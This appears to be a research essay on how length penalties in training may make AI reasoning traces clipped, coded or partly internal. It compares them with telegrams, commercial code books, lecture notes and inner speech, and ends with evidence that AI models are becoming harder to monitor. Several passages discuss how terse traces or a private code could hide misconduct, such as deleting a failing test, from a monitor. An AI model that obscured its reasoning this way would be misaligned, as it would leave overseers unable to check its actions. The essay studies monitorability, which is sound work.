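Here k is greater than 1, which penalizes bursts disproportionately, and c is the penalty for each extra word. If k is 2, two words of 4 bits each add 16 + 16 = 32 to the first part of the formula, while words of 7 bits and 1 bit add 49 + 1 = 50.

The psycholinguist Florian Jaeger tested the hypothesis on the optional English word "that", as in "I think (that) she left". According to *Frequency, Informativity and Word Length*, speakers tend to omit "that" when the verb already makes a following clause predictable. "Think" often precedes a clause, while "confirm" more often precedes a noun, as in "confirm the booking", so a clause after "confirm" is less predictable.

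An example with invented numbers shows how the formula yields this pattern. Suppose a clause follows "think" half the time (1 bit of surprisal) and "confirm" one time in 32 (5 bits), and the first word of the clause carries 4 bits of its own. Without "that", this first word has to convey both that a clause has begun and what it is about, while adding "that" splits this information between two words. The table uses k = 2 and two values of c.

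| | Effort if c = 10 | Effort if c = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| "Think" without "that" | 25 + 10 = 35 | 25 + 50 = 75 |
| "Think" with "that" | 1 + 16 + 20 = 37 | 1 + 16 + 100 = 117 |
| "Confirm" without "that" | 81 + 10 = 91 | 81 + 50 = 131 |
| "Confirm" with "that" | 25 + 16 + 20 = 61 | 25 + 16 + 100 = 141 |

When c, the effort of producing each word, is low, the speaker does best to omit "that" after "think" and keep it after "confirm". When c is high, the speaker does best to omit both, even though omitting "that" after "confirm" makes the sentence harder to process. A length penalty works like a rise in c. It should first remove words that any reader could guess and then, if it is large enough, words whose absence makes the text harder to process.

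A model may also tolerate more omission than a person can. A standard transformer does about the same amount of computation for a surprising token as for a predictable one, so a burst of information does no harm unless it leads to a mistake. Text that a model can predict after long training on one kind of puzzle may not be predictable to an outsider.

### What a price per token should change

A length penalty counts tokens rather than letters, which changes the prediction considerably. Developers usually build a tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, by merging the letter sequences that occur most often in a large body of text. Common words therefore mostly end up as single tokens, so much of the shortening that the law of abbreviation describes has already happened before the model writes anything.

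Replacing "information" with "info" saves seven letters but often no tokens. An unfamiliar clipping such as "informn" may even split into several tokens, more than the full word uses. Abbreviating common words should therefore save a model few tokens. Abbreviating a long, rare name can save more. If a chemical name takes ten tokens and appears 20 times, replacing it with a one-token label after the first mention saves 171 tokens, minus the few needed to introduce the label.

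Dropping words saves more than shortening them. "We need to check whether the number is even" has nine words, and "Check if even" has three. Packing more meaning into each word also helps. In a geometry solution, the word "similar" can replace a sentence saying that two triangles have equal angles and proportional sides. In principle, each token from a 100,000-token vocabulary could carry up to log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6 bits, but ordinary prose carries far less because grammar and context make much of it predictable.

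A larger vocabulary allows shorter expressions, but people have to learn more words. Silvi (2026), in *Efficiency, learnability, and structure in recursive systems of communication*, describes this trade-off in number words. A language with a separate root for every number up to 99 would have very short numerals but 99 roots to memorise. Mandarin and many other languages have roots for one to ten and combine them to form the rest. A large model can store far more terms than a person, so it might settle on a larger vocabulary and shorter expressions, which outsiders would be unable to follow because they wouldn't know the terms.

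Theories of word length assume that the speaker has a fixed set of things to say. Petrini and colleagues, for example, treat word frequencies as given and ask only whether the lengths suit them. A reasoning model can also shorten its text by writing down fewer thoughts.

### What shrinks when reasoning gets shorter

Small models seem to save most of their tokens by writing down fewer thoughts. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 with the simplest kind of length penalty, which gave no reward to attempts longer than 4,000 tokens. The table below shows how the text changed while accuracy on AIME 2024 problems stayed at about 55%. A step is a passage between blank lines, and the last row counts words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively".

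| Average per response | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 461 | 118 |
| Tokens per step | 34 | 29 |
| Words marking doubt or a change of course | 207 | 51 |

The number of steps fell by 74%, but the length of a step fell by only 15%. Words marking doubt became rarer in total, but their number per step barely changed, from 0.45 to 0.43. The model apparently removed whole steps, including the hesitations in them, and shortened the remaining steps only a little. Liu and colleagues also measured Laser-DE, a model that other researchers had trained to be brief. It wrote 175 steps of 37 tokens each, slightly longer than the original model's steps.

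Neither result rules out denser writing under a different penalty. Liu and colleagues' model gained nothing from shortening its text further once it had dropped enough steps to get down to 4,000 tokens. A penalty on every token would continue to reward shorter text. Token counts also can't show whether a 29-token step conveys more than a 34-token step did.

### The entropy test

An informal online post describes an attempt to measure density directly. Its author argued that if training packs more information into each token, the entropy of reasoning text should rise. To test this, the author gave the same prompts to a version of Alibaba's Qwen3-4B trained with reinforcement learning and to an instruction-tuned version told to think before answering, then counted how often each token appeared in the reasoning and calculated the entropy of those frequencies.

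The reinforcement-trained model's entropy was about 0.7 bits lower. Similarly, the reasoning text of a larger model, Qwen3-8B, had markedly lower entropy than its final answers, and lower entropy than text from the base model, which had only been pretrained. It also had lower entropy than prompted reasoning from an instruction-tuned model, though that model belonged to the earlier Qwen2.5 family.

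The author considers this weak evidence against compression. Text written for users contains decoration, such as varied adjectives, which raises entropy without conveying much. Training might strip the decoration first and only later compress the reasoning itself, in which case entropy would dip and then rise in a J-shaped curve. The author could not find a public training run with enough saved checkpoints to check for this pattern.

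A more basic problem, which the post mentions in a footnote, is that the entropy of token frequencies ignores context, so it is only an upper limit on the information per token. Consider a text that repeats the four words A, B, C, D in that order. All four are equally frequent, so the frequency entropy is 2 bits, but after the first word the reader can predict the rest with certainty. A text whose words are drawn independently, with the probabilities of the four-word code, has a lower frequency entropy of 1.75 bits but conveys more information, because each word carries the full 1.75 bits.

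Compression can lower frequency entropy. If a model names a long expression "x" and then writes "x" fifty times, one token becomes very common and the entropy tends to fall, although each "x" stands for the whole expression. High entropy also doesn't guarantee useful content. Tokens picked at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would carry 16.6 bits each but wouldn't help solve a problem.

### Entropy in context

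A better measure is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the next token, averaged over the text. This is the average surprisal expected per token under those probabilities, given the preceding text. *PEAR* (2025) measured it on four sets of mathematics problems and found that responses with higher entropy were typically longer and more exploratory.

This is the opposite of what packing would produce, but differences in problem difficulty may explain some of it. On an easy problem, a model predicts the next token with high confidence and also finishes in few tokens. The comparison doesn't show what happens to the wording when a model has to solve the same problem in fewer tokens.

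Some developers now use the relationship as a training signal. *PEAR* rewards low entropy in the reasoning, and *InfoDensity* (2026) rewards entropy that falls fast and ends low. *InfoDensity* uses "information-dense" to describe text in which the model quickly becomes certain, whereas in linguistics density means the surprisal per word. These rewards should make reasoning text more predictable to the model that writes it, but they may not make it more predictable to other readers.

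Liu and colleagues' training runs produced something like the proposed J-shaped curve. Average entropy fell and then rose while the limit on length stayed in place. But the rise depended on clipping, which caps how much the training algorithm can change a token's probability in one update. With the usual cap, entropy collapsed and did not recover. It rose again only when the researchers loosened the cap on increases, which had mostly limited improbable tokens such as "Wait" and "Alternatively".

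With their full method, the responses also grew longer again as entropy rose, which looks more like a model exploring more options than one compressing its wording. The finished models don't show a consistent link between brevity and entropy either. Liu and colleagues' model and Laser-DE both wrote much less than the original model, but Liu and colleagues' had slightly more high-entropy tokens than the original and Laser-DE had far fewer.

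Gwak and colleagues measured how information is spread through a reasoning trace by calculating the average entropy of each step. In correct solutions, entropy typically fluctuated at the start, settled down and then declined almost to zero. To test whether this shape was a sign of good reasoning, they sampled five traces per question and selected one by its shape alone. On AIME 2025, a model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's output was right 40% of the time on average. Picking the trace with the fewest sudden jumps between steps raised this to 53%, and picking the one with the most lowered it to 27%. Picking the trace whose entropy varied most over its whole length gave 52%, compared with 33% for the trace whose entropy varied least.

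The stronger Qwen3-8B improved only slightly, from 67% to 69% or 70%. For a third model, on a different competition, traces that were even overall did better than uneven ones. The benefit of smooth steps was more consistent.

Gwak and colleagues attribute the uneven overall flow of information to the lack of a listener. They argue that human speakers keep the flow steady so that others can follow, which a model solving a problem doesn't need to do. That may be right, but the flow might also decline over a mathematician's written solution, since the last lines of a proof are often the easiest to predict. The human evidence also concerns words within sentences, a much smaller scale than the steps of a long solution.

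The clipped style that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute describe in the newest models fits the prediction that a penalty on each token leads models to drop words. It could be the rising part of the J-shaped curve, which the small models may never have reached, but descriptions of style alone can't confirm this. A test would give successive checkpoints of one model the same problems and measure the entropy in context and the number of tokens the model needs to make the same argument.

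## Telegraphic writing and the omission of recoverable words

A penalty on every token encourages a model to leave words out, as people did when they paid for telegrams by the word. Linguists call this clipped style telegraphic. It keeps most content words, such as nouns and main verbs, but drops articles ("a" and "the"), copulas (forms of "be", as in "the door is open"), subjects such as "I", and many prepositions. An old composition manual quoted by the bookseller Alibris recommends writing telegrams mainly with nouns and verbs, and using prepositions only rarely.

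Writers can omit these words because they are usually recoverable, that is, a reader can work out their meaning from the grammar of the remaining words, the topic, or the setting in which the text appears. The table shortens one sentence in stages. The commas are included to make it easier to read, though most telegrams had none.

| Version | Words | What restores the latest omission |
|---|---|---|
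| I am leaving Boston on the noon train and I will meet you at the station. | 16 | |
| I am leaving Boston on noon train and I will meet you at station. | 14 | Grammar: "train" and "station" need an article |
| Leaving Boston on noon train, will meet you at station. | 10 | Setting: the sender has signed the message |
| Leaving Boston noon train, will meet you station. | 8 | Topic: people travel on trains and meet at stations |
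| Leaving noon train, will meet you station. | 7 | Setting: the heading gives the telegram's place of origin |
| Leaving noon train, meet station. | 5 | Nothing |

In the last version, the sender may be promising to meet the reader at the station or asking the reader to meet the train. Cutting only "will" or only "you" would have been safe, because either word is enough to show who is meeting whom. Cutting several words can therefore leave readers unable to recover the meaning, even when each word could be cut safely on its own.

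Similar gaps could matter in reasoning text. If a clipped trace contains the words "delete failing test", the model may be planning to delete the test, listing an option it will reject, or repeating what the user asked for. The missing words ("I will", "I could", "the user wants me to") are short and common, but a monitor needs them to identify misconduct.

Headlines show that the choice of words to omit depends on what the reader already knows. *Towards Computing Inferences from English News Headlines* (2019) describes their syntax as telegraphic and cites the linguist Straumann's term for the style, "block language". In the collections that *Cross-Register Projection for Headline Part of Speech Tagging* (2021) compares, headlines average 7 tokens and sentences of ordinary web text average 15. Headlines lack articles, as telegrams do. They also contain almost no pronouns and use more proper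 names, because no earlier text tells the reader who "she" is. A headline has to make sense to strangers, whereas a telegram to a relative can rely on shared knowledge. A length penalty pressures a model to cut words, but it doesn't give the model a newspaper's reason to keep the names that strangers need.

### Paying by the word

Telegraph charges are the nearest human equivalent of a length penalty, and advice to customers closely followed how the charges worked. In *How to Write Telegrams Properly*, Ross (1928) told Americans to drop "a" and "the" first, then "we", "I" and "that". Ross cut a sample message about a hurried departure from 49 words to 33. Ross thought the short version was just as clear, but it ends with "get taxi for train are leaving now", which omits the original's "we" before "are leaving". Without "we", the only sign that a new sentence has begun is that "train" and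 "are" don't agree.

A message that looked shorter could cost more. The companies counted each digit as a word and an ending such as "th" as another, so "20th" counted as three words and "twentieth" as one, while "1000000" counted as seven and "one million" as two. They also charged for each punctuation mark as a word, so few people sent any, and Ross suggested writing "stop" where a message would otherwise be unclear.

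An ordinary telegram of one word cost the same as one of ten, so senders had no financial incentive to cut below ten words. Liu and colleagues' length penalty had a similar threshold at 4,000 tokens.

Foreign correspondents paid high cable rates and shortened their messages much more. Ross shows how a 20-word report could become seven words: "Enemy unmet unseen account entanglements upthrown night." Omission accounts for only part of the saving, since "upthrown" has the same letters as "thrown up" but counts as one word. A stranger who knows this is a war report can still work out most of it. Ross considered the style unsuitable for ordinary messages and warned that some customers sacrificed clarity to save a few cents.

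### Code books

Omission can shorten a message only until the remaining words are ones a reader couldn't restore. To save more, businesses used code books, in which one word stood for a whole phrase. According to Bellovin's *Compression, Correction, Confidentiality, and Comprehension*, sending twenty words across the Atlantic cost $100 in 1866. In a travellers' code of 1896, GULLIBLE meant that customs had seized the sender's baggage. A stockbroking firm's code of 1910 used REVERE for a 31-word sentence explaining that the wires had been down and the firm would try to carry out the customer's order the next day.

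Bentley (1906), in *Bentley's Complete Phrase Code*, promised savings of at least 50%. McVey (2002), in *telegraphese 2*, compared coded messages with five examples of telegraphic English from a linguist's study. The coded messages had far fewer words in every case.

Most people could fill in the missing words in "Baggage seized customs". Without the codebook, they could not understand GULLIBLE, a code word for the same message, because grammar, topic and setting don't connect that word with baggage. Omitting words, by contrast, makes a message only gradually harder for outsiders to understand, and more context reduces the difficulty.

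Most commercial codes were meant to save money, but they also hid messages from casual readers. A 1926 police code offered "a certain guarantee of secrecy", according to its compilers. This protection was weak when anyone could buy the codebook, as with the travellers' code, which sold for $5.

Even experienced readers could mistake clipped English for code. Bellovin retells the story of a New York brokerage that received an unsigned message reading "One leopard and seventy monkeys permit Otho". The staff tried several code books before one employee realized that his son, who was arriving from Africa on the steamship Otho, wanted help with an import permit for the animals. A model grading this message for legibility would probably have scored it poorly, although the right reader could recover its full meaning. The same may be true of some of GPT-6 Astra's unclear phrases.

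The opposite mistake, reading a code word as an ordinary one, can do more harm. A businessman named Primrose sent a telegram that mixed ordinary words with a private code, in which BAY meant "I have bought". A transmission error changed BAY to BUY. The recipient read BUY as an instruction to buy more wool, and Primrose lost $20,000. Nothing in the telegram marked which words were in code. A monitor reading a model's reasoning faces the same problem if the model uses an ordinary word in a private sense.

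Compression also removes the redundancy that helps a reader notice errors. Some compilers of code books put a little of it back. *Codes* explains that in a good code book, every code word differed from every other by at least two letters, so one wrong letter produced a word that wasn't in the book. Clipped reasoning has no such safeguard. In a full sentence, the surrounding words may show that a word is wrong or has changed its meaning, but a three-word note offers fewer clues.

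Code makers adapted whenever the authorities changed the definition of a chargeable word. International rules of 1903 limited a word to ten letters and required it to be pronounceable in one of eight languages. A card published in 1907 converted digits into pronounceable syllables. Under another code, senders could insert the letter A wherever a word needed it, and recipients were to remove it. Bentley gave every code word five letters so that customers could join any two and pay for one. When new rules in 1929 required a minimum share of vowels instead of pronounceability, code makers changed their words again.

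Officials tried to close some of the loopholes. Under New Zealand's *Telegraph Regulations* of 1908, "Hydepark" counted as two words because joining them was contrary to normal usage.

These tricks made messages cheaper but no easier to understand. If reinforcement learning adapts reasoning text just as thoroughly to a pressure to use fewer tokens, the text's odd features should save tokens. A model could also develop something like a code book. The sender and recipient of a coded telegram each needed a copy, but a model writes and reads its reasoning with the same parameters, so it could store the code there, and outsiders would have no separate book to consult.

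### Clipped reasoning in DeepSeek V3.2

DeepSeek V3.2 is a useful test case because its developers trained it with a length penalty. They also rewarded it for not mixing languages. A writer on the forum LessWrong gave the model puzzles about the order of events named after animals and looked at how its reasoning text changed from beginning to end.

Early sentences were fairly complete, while later ones were clipped and often lacked verbs. As the traces went on, copulas became less frequent and more punctuation marks had no space after them, as in "1,2,3,4". The writer describes these measures as crude, but the decline in copulas appeared at several temperature settings (temperature controls how random the choice of tokens is).

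The model's loss of copulas is expected in telegraphic writing, because they are among the easiest words to recover and omitting one usually saves a token. The model also abbreviates words, which is different from omitting them. In one trace, it listed short forms for the animal names, and the writer checked how many tokens they used.

| Full name | Tokens | Short form | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
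| Dog | 1 | Dg | 2 |
| Fish | 1 | Fs | 2 |
| Cat | 1 | Ct | 1 |
| Bird | 1 | Bd | 1 |

None of these four short forms uses fewer tokens than the full form, and two use more. A later passage also shrank from 92 tokens to 89 when the writer spelled out the abbreviated names.

A telegraph customer who wrote "20th" made the same mistake by following the habits of ordinary writing instead of the price list. The LessWrong writer concludes that V3.2 is imitating people who jot down their reasoning in a hurry rather than inventing a compressed language.

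A typing error in Chinese supports this view. One model's trace contained a phrase meaning roughly "also don't know" with a wrong last character, 到 instead of 道. Both are pronounced *dào*, so people typing phonetically can easily pick the wrong one. A model doesn't use a keyboard, so it probably learned the error from text that people had typed. This is good evidence that the phrase has a human source, but that source may not have been someone's working notes, because people make such errors in forum posts and chat messages too.

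### Imitation and optimisation

Imitation can explain where the abbreviations came from, but the length penalty may still explain why the model uses this style so often. Suppose V3.2 sometimes wrote like a hurried note-taker, and those attempts were shorter because they left out verbs. The penalty would then have reinforced the whole style, including abbreviations that did not shorten the text.

The waste is also too small for training to correct easily. Attempts at the same problem often differ in length by hundreds of tokens, which would hide the effect of three extra tokens. On this account, the abbreviations are by-products of a style that does save tokens.

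The penalty doesn't easily explain why the text becomes more clipped as it goes on, because it is the same for a token at the end of a trace as for one at the beginning. One possible explanation is that omitted words become easier to recover, since the events and rules of the puzzle are familiar by then and a few words are enough to refer to them. The model may also be imitating people's notes, which may become more hurried as they go on. A model that has learned to continue text will also tend to keep up a clipped style once it has begun.

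The LessWrong analysis can't distinguish between these explanations because it covers only finished models. Comparing V3.2 with a version trained without the length penalty would help. If that version dropped just as many words from its sentences, imitation would be enough to explain the clipped style. If its sentences stayed complete, the penalty must have encouraged the style, even though the style came from people.

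In either case, the findings count against the idea that V3.2 has developed its own efficient code, at least for these puzzles. The writer acknowledges that the puzzles are a narrow test because they call for only a few kinds of reasoning. The writer also read hundreds of traces from various open-weight models, and those too seemed to be written in human shorthand. The strange vocabulary of OpenAI's early reasoning models is a separate problem, which the writer thinks may have other causes.

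Human shorthand can still be hard for other people to read. V3.2's animal names cause little trouble because the model lists its abbreviations before it uses them, but a monitor that sees only the last page of the trace may miss that list.

### Asking for shorter reasoning

Some researchers have asked models to write tersely, which shows how much text a model can do without. In *Chain of Draft*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025) told models to think step by step but use at most five words per step, and showed them a few handwritten examples. In one problem, Jason has 20 lollipops, gives some to Denny and is left with 12. The usual method produces several full sentences about Jason and Denny, while the terse draft is "20 - x = 12; x = 20 - 12 = 8". A reader who has seen the question can tell that x is the number of lollipops Denny received, but a reader with only the draft could not.

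The table gives the results for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Task | Accuracy with no reasoning | Accuracy with full reasoning | Accuracy with drafts | Tokens, full reasoning | Tokens, drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | 64.6% | 95.8% | 91.4% | 190 | 40 |
| School arithmetic, no examples in the prompt | 61.9% | 90.4% | 65.5% | 249 | 74 |
| Dates | 84.3% | 87.0% | 89.7% | 173 | 31 |
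| Sports | 90.6% | 93.2% | 97.3% | 189 | 14 |
| Coin flips | 85.2% | 100% | 100% | 135 | 19 |

The paper's headline claim, that drafts can use as little as 7.6% of the usual tokens, comes from the sports questions. Claude could answer about 90% of those correctly without reasoning, so most of the text it normally wrote was unnecessary. Reasoning made the biggest difference on school arithmetic, where drafts used 79% fewer tokens and lowered accuracy by about four percentage points. OpenAI's GPT-4o results on that task were almost the same.

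Without examples to copy, Claude still wrote short drafts, but it was hardly more accurate than with no reasoning at all. GPT-4o did better, with 84.4% accuracy compared with 94.8% for full reasoning. Xu and colleagues suspect that models see few drafts of this kind in training. These results complicate the imitation account of V3.2. If pretraining on human notes were enough to make a model good at terse reasoning, Claude should have done well without examples. Pretraining may teach a model the style of hurried notes, but the model may need further training to reason well in that style. However, the models tested are much older than V3.2, and Xu and colleagues did not train them to reason in drafts.

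Later work questions how widely the method applies. *Efficient Reasoning via Chain of Unconscious Thought* (2025) objects that some steps need more than five words, and that a model might write more steps to compensate for the limit. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the total length still fell sharply, but the problems were easy. *Chain of Draft for Software Engineering* (2025) points out that programming depends more on context and precision than school mathematics does. The rules of algebra help a reader restore a skipped step in an equation, but they can't restore the name of the file that a programmer meant to change.

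Training with a length penalty has similarly mixed results. In the two 2026 experiments described earlier, the milder penalty did not reduce average accuracy, but the harsher one did. Shortening the reasoning seems to do little harm while it still contains unnecessary words or steps.

Xu and colleagues describe their drafts as transparent, but they measured only accuracy, tokens and speed, not whether outsiders could follow the text. Their results for small models are at best indirect evidence on that question. Accuracy on school arithmetic fell when these models wrote drafts instead of full reasoning, from 59.1% to 43.1% for a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters and from 77.7% to 50.9% for Zoom's own model with 2.3 billion, although both had examples to copy. The small models may have written worse drafts, or they may have been less able to fill in what the drafts left out. If the second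 explanation is right, a monitor that is weaker than the model it watches will also recover less from a clipped trace, even when it has the whole context.

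## Notes and inner speech, where writer and reader are the same

Unlike a telegram, which is written for someone else, reasoning text is written for the model's own use. Its closest human counterparts are therefore private notes and inner speech, the silent talk in people's heads. In both, people already know the topic and can leave it out. For example, "Ring back before four" is enough for the person who wrote it, but anyone else would have to ask who should ring whom, and about what.

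English sentences normally need a subject. Spanish speakers can drop it, as in *llegué tarde* ("arrived late"), because the verb ending shows who arrived. English verbs rarely show this, yet diarists write "Woke late, missed train". Bailey, Haegeman and Hornsby (2023), in *Notes on Register Variation and Subject Ellipsis in Coordination*, argue that neither the Spanish pattern nor the dropping of an established topic adequately explains such omissions in abbreviated written English. They also use the term "global topic", which is roughly what a whole text is about. A diary's global topic is usually its author. The global topic of reasoning text is usually the user's problem, so a monitor that can't see the prompt may struggle to fill in missing subjects, as would someone reading a loose page from a stranger's diary.

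### Notes taken in a hurry

*Note-Taking English as a Simplified Register* (Janda, 1985) classed students' notes with other simplified registers, such as the speech adults use with babies. The notes lacked many of the small words that people left out of telegrams, which were charged by the word. The students were short of time instead. *Note Taking and Learning* (Boch and Piolat, 2005) reports that a student writes 0.3 to 0.4 words per second while a lecturer speaks 2 to 3. At those rates, a student who wrote every word in full could record only a tenth to a fifth of the lecture.

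Abbreviations make note-taking faster but can make the notes harder to read later. Students sometimes write the same word in several different ways during one lecture, apparently because they haven't decided on a form, and the surrounding words don't always reveal what an abbreviation stood for. Students copy most of what the lecturer writes on the board and take down definitions even when they don't understand them, but they tend to skip asides and exchanges with the class. Boch and Piolat point out that these often contain the examples and explanations that students need to understand the rest.

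DeepSeek V3.2's abbreviated animal names may be a relic of the time pressure on human note-takers, since they save pen strokes but not tokens.

### Who can read the notes later

Someone who rereads notes soon after a lecture can fill many of the gaps from memory. *Note-Taking Functions and Techniques* (Kiewra et al., 1991) compared students who attended a lecture and reviewed their own notes with students who missed it and reviewed borrowed ones. Those who attended recalled more, but they had also heard the lecture, so the comparison can't show how much reading their own notes helped. Experiments like this usually test students within days or weeks, so they don't show how well people understand their notes years later.

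Colleagues can also fail to understand each other's notes. Sheppard and colleagues (2008), in *Ambiguous Abbreviations*, tested hospital staff on abbreviations from children's medical records. Paediatric doctors recognised more of them than other health professionals, but even the doctors did not recognise them all.

Shorthand shows that writing can be very compact without being private. Isaac Pitman published his system in 1837, and John Robert Gregg his in 1888. Both systems represent sounds with simple strokes. Pitman distinguishes "p" from "b" by the thickness of the stroke, and Gregg by its length. Shorthand saves pen strokes rather than words, so a trained secretary can turn the marks back into full sentences. Schools taught both systems from published manuals, so other trained readers could usually follow a writer who kept to the rules.

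Samuel Pepys wrote his diary in the 1660s in a shorthand that Thomas Shelton had published. John Smith, who began transcribing it in 1819, spent about three years on the task, apparently unaware that Pepys's library contained Shelton's manual. Charles Dickens also learned a published shorthand, as a young reporter, but he added symbols of his own that no manual could have explained. Scholars could not read one of his shorthand letters from 1859, and volunteers deciphered most of it only in 2022.

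A model can't add a symbol to its vocabulary while it reasons, so any private shorthand would have to reuse existing tokens in new combinations or with new meanings.

### Paper as extra memory

Notes also help people think. Boch and Piolat describe a 1999 experiment in which Cary and Carlson asked students to calculate the pay of salespeople who earned a fixed salary plus a percentage of their sales. The students could not see the pay rates, hours and sales figures all at once, so they had to remember some of them or write them down. Students allowed to take notes got more answers right and settled on more stable methods.

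In 2001, Cary and Carlson gave students a series of calculations in which they needed some results again later. Students who were allowed to take notes switched between paper and memory, depending on the effort and benefit of each. At points where writing a result down wasn't worth the effort, they tended to remember it instead.

An outsider reading these students' notes would see only some of the intermediate results. Even if the notes were legible, they might not show how a student got from one number to the next.

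### Speech that turns inward

The psychologist Lev Vygotsky gave the classic account of inner speech in *Thought and Language* (1934). Young children often talk aloud to themselves while they play or work, and Vygotsky thought that this private speech turned into silent inner speech. Jean Piaget had seen it as a sign that children can't yet take a listener's point of view, and expected it to fade as they became more sociable. Vygotsky observed that private speech became harder for others to understand between the ages of three and seven, while the same children were getting better at talking to other people. If it were just a failed attempt at communication, it should have become clearer.

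Vygotsky thought inner speech was highly abbreviated and consisted mostly of predicates, the parts of sentences used to describe what a subject is or does. People waiting for a tram may say only "Coming!" when it appears, because they all know what they are waiting for. In inner speech, the speaker always knows what the subject is, so they can nearly always leave it out.

Vygotsky also distinguished a word's meaning, as a dictionary records it, from its sense, which is everything the word brings to mind for a person in a particular context. For someone in a dispute with a builder, "kitchen" may bring to mind the cracked tiles, the unpaid bill and the phone call they are putting off. He believed that sense dominates in inner speech, so one word can stand for what would take many sentences to explain to someone else. An outsider who could read such speech would find some words missing and the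 meanings of others changed.

Vygotsky could not observe inner speech directly, so he inferred its form from children's private speech. Charles Fernyhough (2004), in *Alien Voices and Inner Dialogue*, proposed that adults have both a condensed form, close to the one Vygotsky described, and an expanded form that resembles ordinary conversation. In this account, inner speech is normally condensed and expands under stress or during a difficult task. Vygotsky had seen something similar in children, who talked to themselves almost twice as much when he put obstacles in their way, such as leaving out a pencil they needed for a drawing. Later studies have also generally found more private speech on harder tasks.

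The evidence for condensed inner speech in adults is weaker. In *The Rate of Inner Speech*, Korba (1990) had people solve verbal problems silently and then spell out their reasoning in full. They would have had to speak at more than 4,000 words per minute to say the full version in the time they took to solve the problems. They may have used very condensed inner speech, or they may have done much of the work without words. In *The Varieties of Inner Speech*, McCarthy-Jones and Fernyhough (2011) gave students a questionnaire, and far fewer reported condensed inner speech than reported inner conversations. Condensed inner speech may be less common than Vygotsky supposed, or people may be bad at noticing it.

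### Routine and difficult problems

If reasoning text resembles inner speech, it should be most condensed on routine tasks and fuller on difficult ones. Length penalties should have a similar effect, because they favor brevity most strongly on problems the model already solves reliably. DeepSeek V3.2 also wrote in a more clipped style later in its traces, when the people and rules of a puzzle were presumably familiar.

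Other evidence suggests the opposite. Jose found that harder questions led to less legible reasoning, although some of those results came from a faulty copy of DeepSeek-R1. The worst passages from Claude Mythos 5 came from long attempts at a card puzzle. The model had practised such puzzles a great deal, so the task was routine in one sense, but the deals that led to long attempts may have been hard.

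A model usually writes more when a problem is difficult, but its sentences don't necessarily become more complete. A person working on a hard problem may spell things out to keep track of them. Outcome-based training teaches a model to do the same only if fuller sentences more often lead to the right answer. Researchers could test whether difficulty leads to fuller sentences by counting how often a model leaves out subjects, verbs and explanations when solving easy and hard versions of the same puzzle.

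### What a model has besides its text

A person's notes can rely on memories that aren't on the page. "Same trick as Leeds" may remind an engineer of a week's work. A model can use such a note only if the Leeds job appears in its current text (the prompt, its own writing and any tool results) or if it learned about the job in training.

This should make reasoning text easier for outsiders to read than a diary. A monitor with the full transcript has the same information about the situation as the model and lacks only the model's training. Under Vygotsky's account, by contrast, much of a private word's sense comes from experiences that no reader could share.

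However, a model has more to work with than the visible words. For each token, a transformer computes and stores vectors at every layer, which it can use when producing later tokens. The vectors stored at an ordinary word such as "so" may contain a partial result that the word doesn't express. A fresh copy of the model reading the same text would compute essentially the same vectors. Unlike a person's notes, a model's notes therefore don't become harder for it to read over time, unless earlier text is deleted. A different model would compute different vectors from the same words and might not recover the partial result.

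Writing also gives a model more computation, since each token takes another pass through the model's layers. *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) mentions earlier findings that recent models can get better results with filler tokens or repeated copies of a problem, neither of which adds information about the problem. Some apparently useless reasoning text may help in the same way, so we can't assume that every word records something the model needs to remember.

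### How much models can leave unwritten

The note-taking experiments suggest a second prediction, that reasoning text should contain only what a model can't work out or keep track of internally. If so, a model that can do more internally should write less. Researchers measure this ability by giving models problems and requiring them to answer without writing out steps. They then estimate how long people would need for the hardest problems a model can solve this way.

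In December 2025, ryan_greenblatt estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could solve half of the mathematics problems that take a typical entrant in the AIME competition 3.5 minutes. This figure had been doubling every nine months. At that rate, it would have reached about 7 minutes by September 2026. Opus 4.5 itself estimated the human times.

Progress since then appears to have been much faster. On December 2, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published new results in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) and an accompanying technical report. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems without writing down any steps that would take strong competition students an estimated 40 minutes, while the best result among the models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. AISI and ryan_greenblatt describe different groups of students,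 so their figures aren't directly comparable, but the 6-minute and 40-minute figures both come from AISI's own tests. In the technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

The causes seem to lie mostly outside the training that rewards short reasoning. In November, OpenAI reported that models reason better without written steps when their base model has a lower perplexity, and that some changes in architecture also help. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It is 2 raised to the power of the average surprisal in bits, so an average of 3 bits per token gives a perplexity of 8, as if the model were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. draganover collects further evidence that lower perplexity goes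 with better reasoning without written steps, and urges all leading developers to publish figures on this.

One plausible reason is that people often write down a result without the steps that led to it. A textbook may give only the solution to an equation, which a model can predict reliably only by memorising it or working it out internally. Getting better at predicting such text would also improve the model's silent reasoning. If this is right, the ability to reason silently would keep growing without the length penalty, although the model might have less reason to use it.

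These tests show what models can do when they aren't allowed to write, but not what they leave out when they are. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, Claude normally wrote out its reasoning even for sports questions that it could mostly answer without any. The prediction should therefore hold only when models have some incentive to write less, since otherwise they have no reason to omit a step they could do without writing. Even with that incentive, a model may keep writing a step if doing so makes its answer more reliable.

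There are signs that Astra uses this ability. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) describes safety researchers' view that the model does less of its reasoning in visible text. That would fit the prediction, but the evidence would be more convincing if researchers showed that the steps missing from Astra's ordinary reasoning were the same ones it could do internally.

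Reasoning text can become shorter and less informative without any change in its language if the model leaves out steps rather than clipping its sentences. A model that can multiply 8,734 by 6,892 internally may write only "8,734 × 6,892 = 60,194,728", which a reader can check with a calculator. If the model writes "The second approach won't work", the sentence is just as clear, but a reader can't tell what the model considered before reaching that conclusion.

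Long, difficult tasks should still require some written reasoning, because even Astra can do only a limited amount internally. According to 凤凰网, AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly for misconduct that requires long reasoning. AISI also found that even the newer models have trouble keeping specified content out of reasoning that runs to tens of thousands of words.

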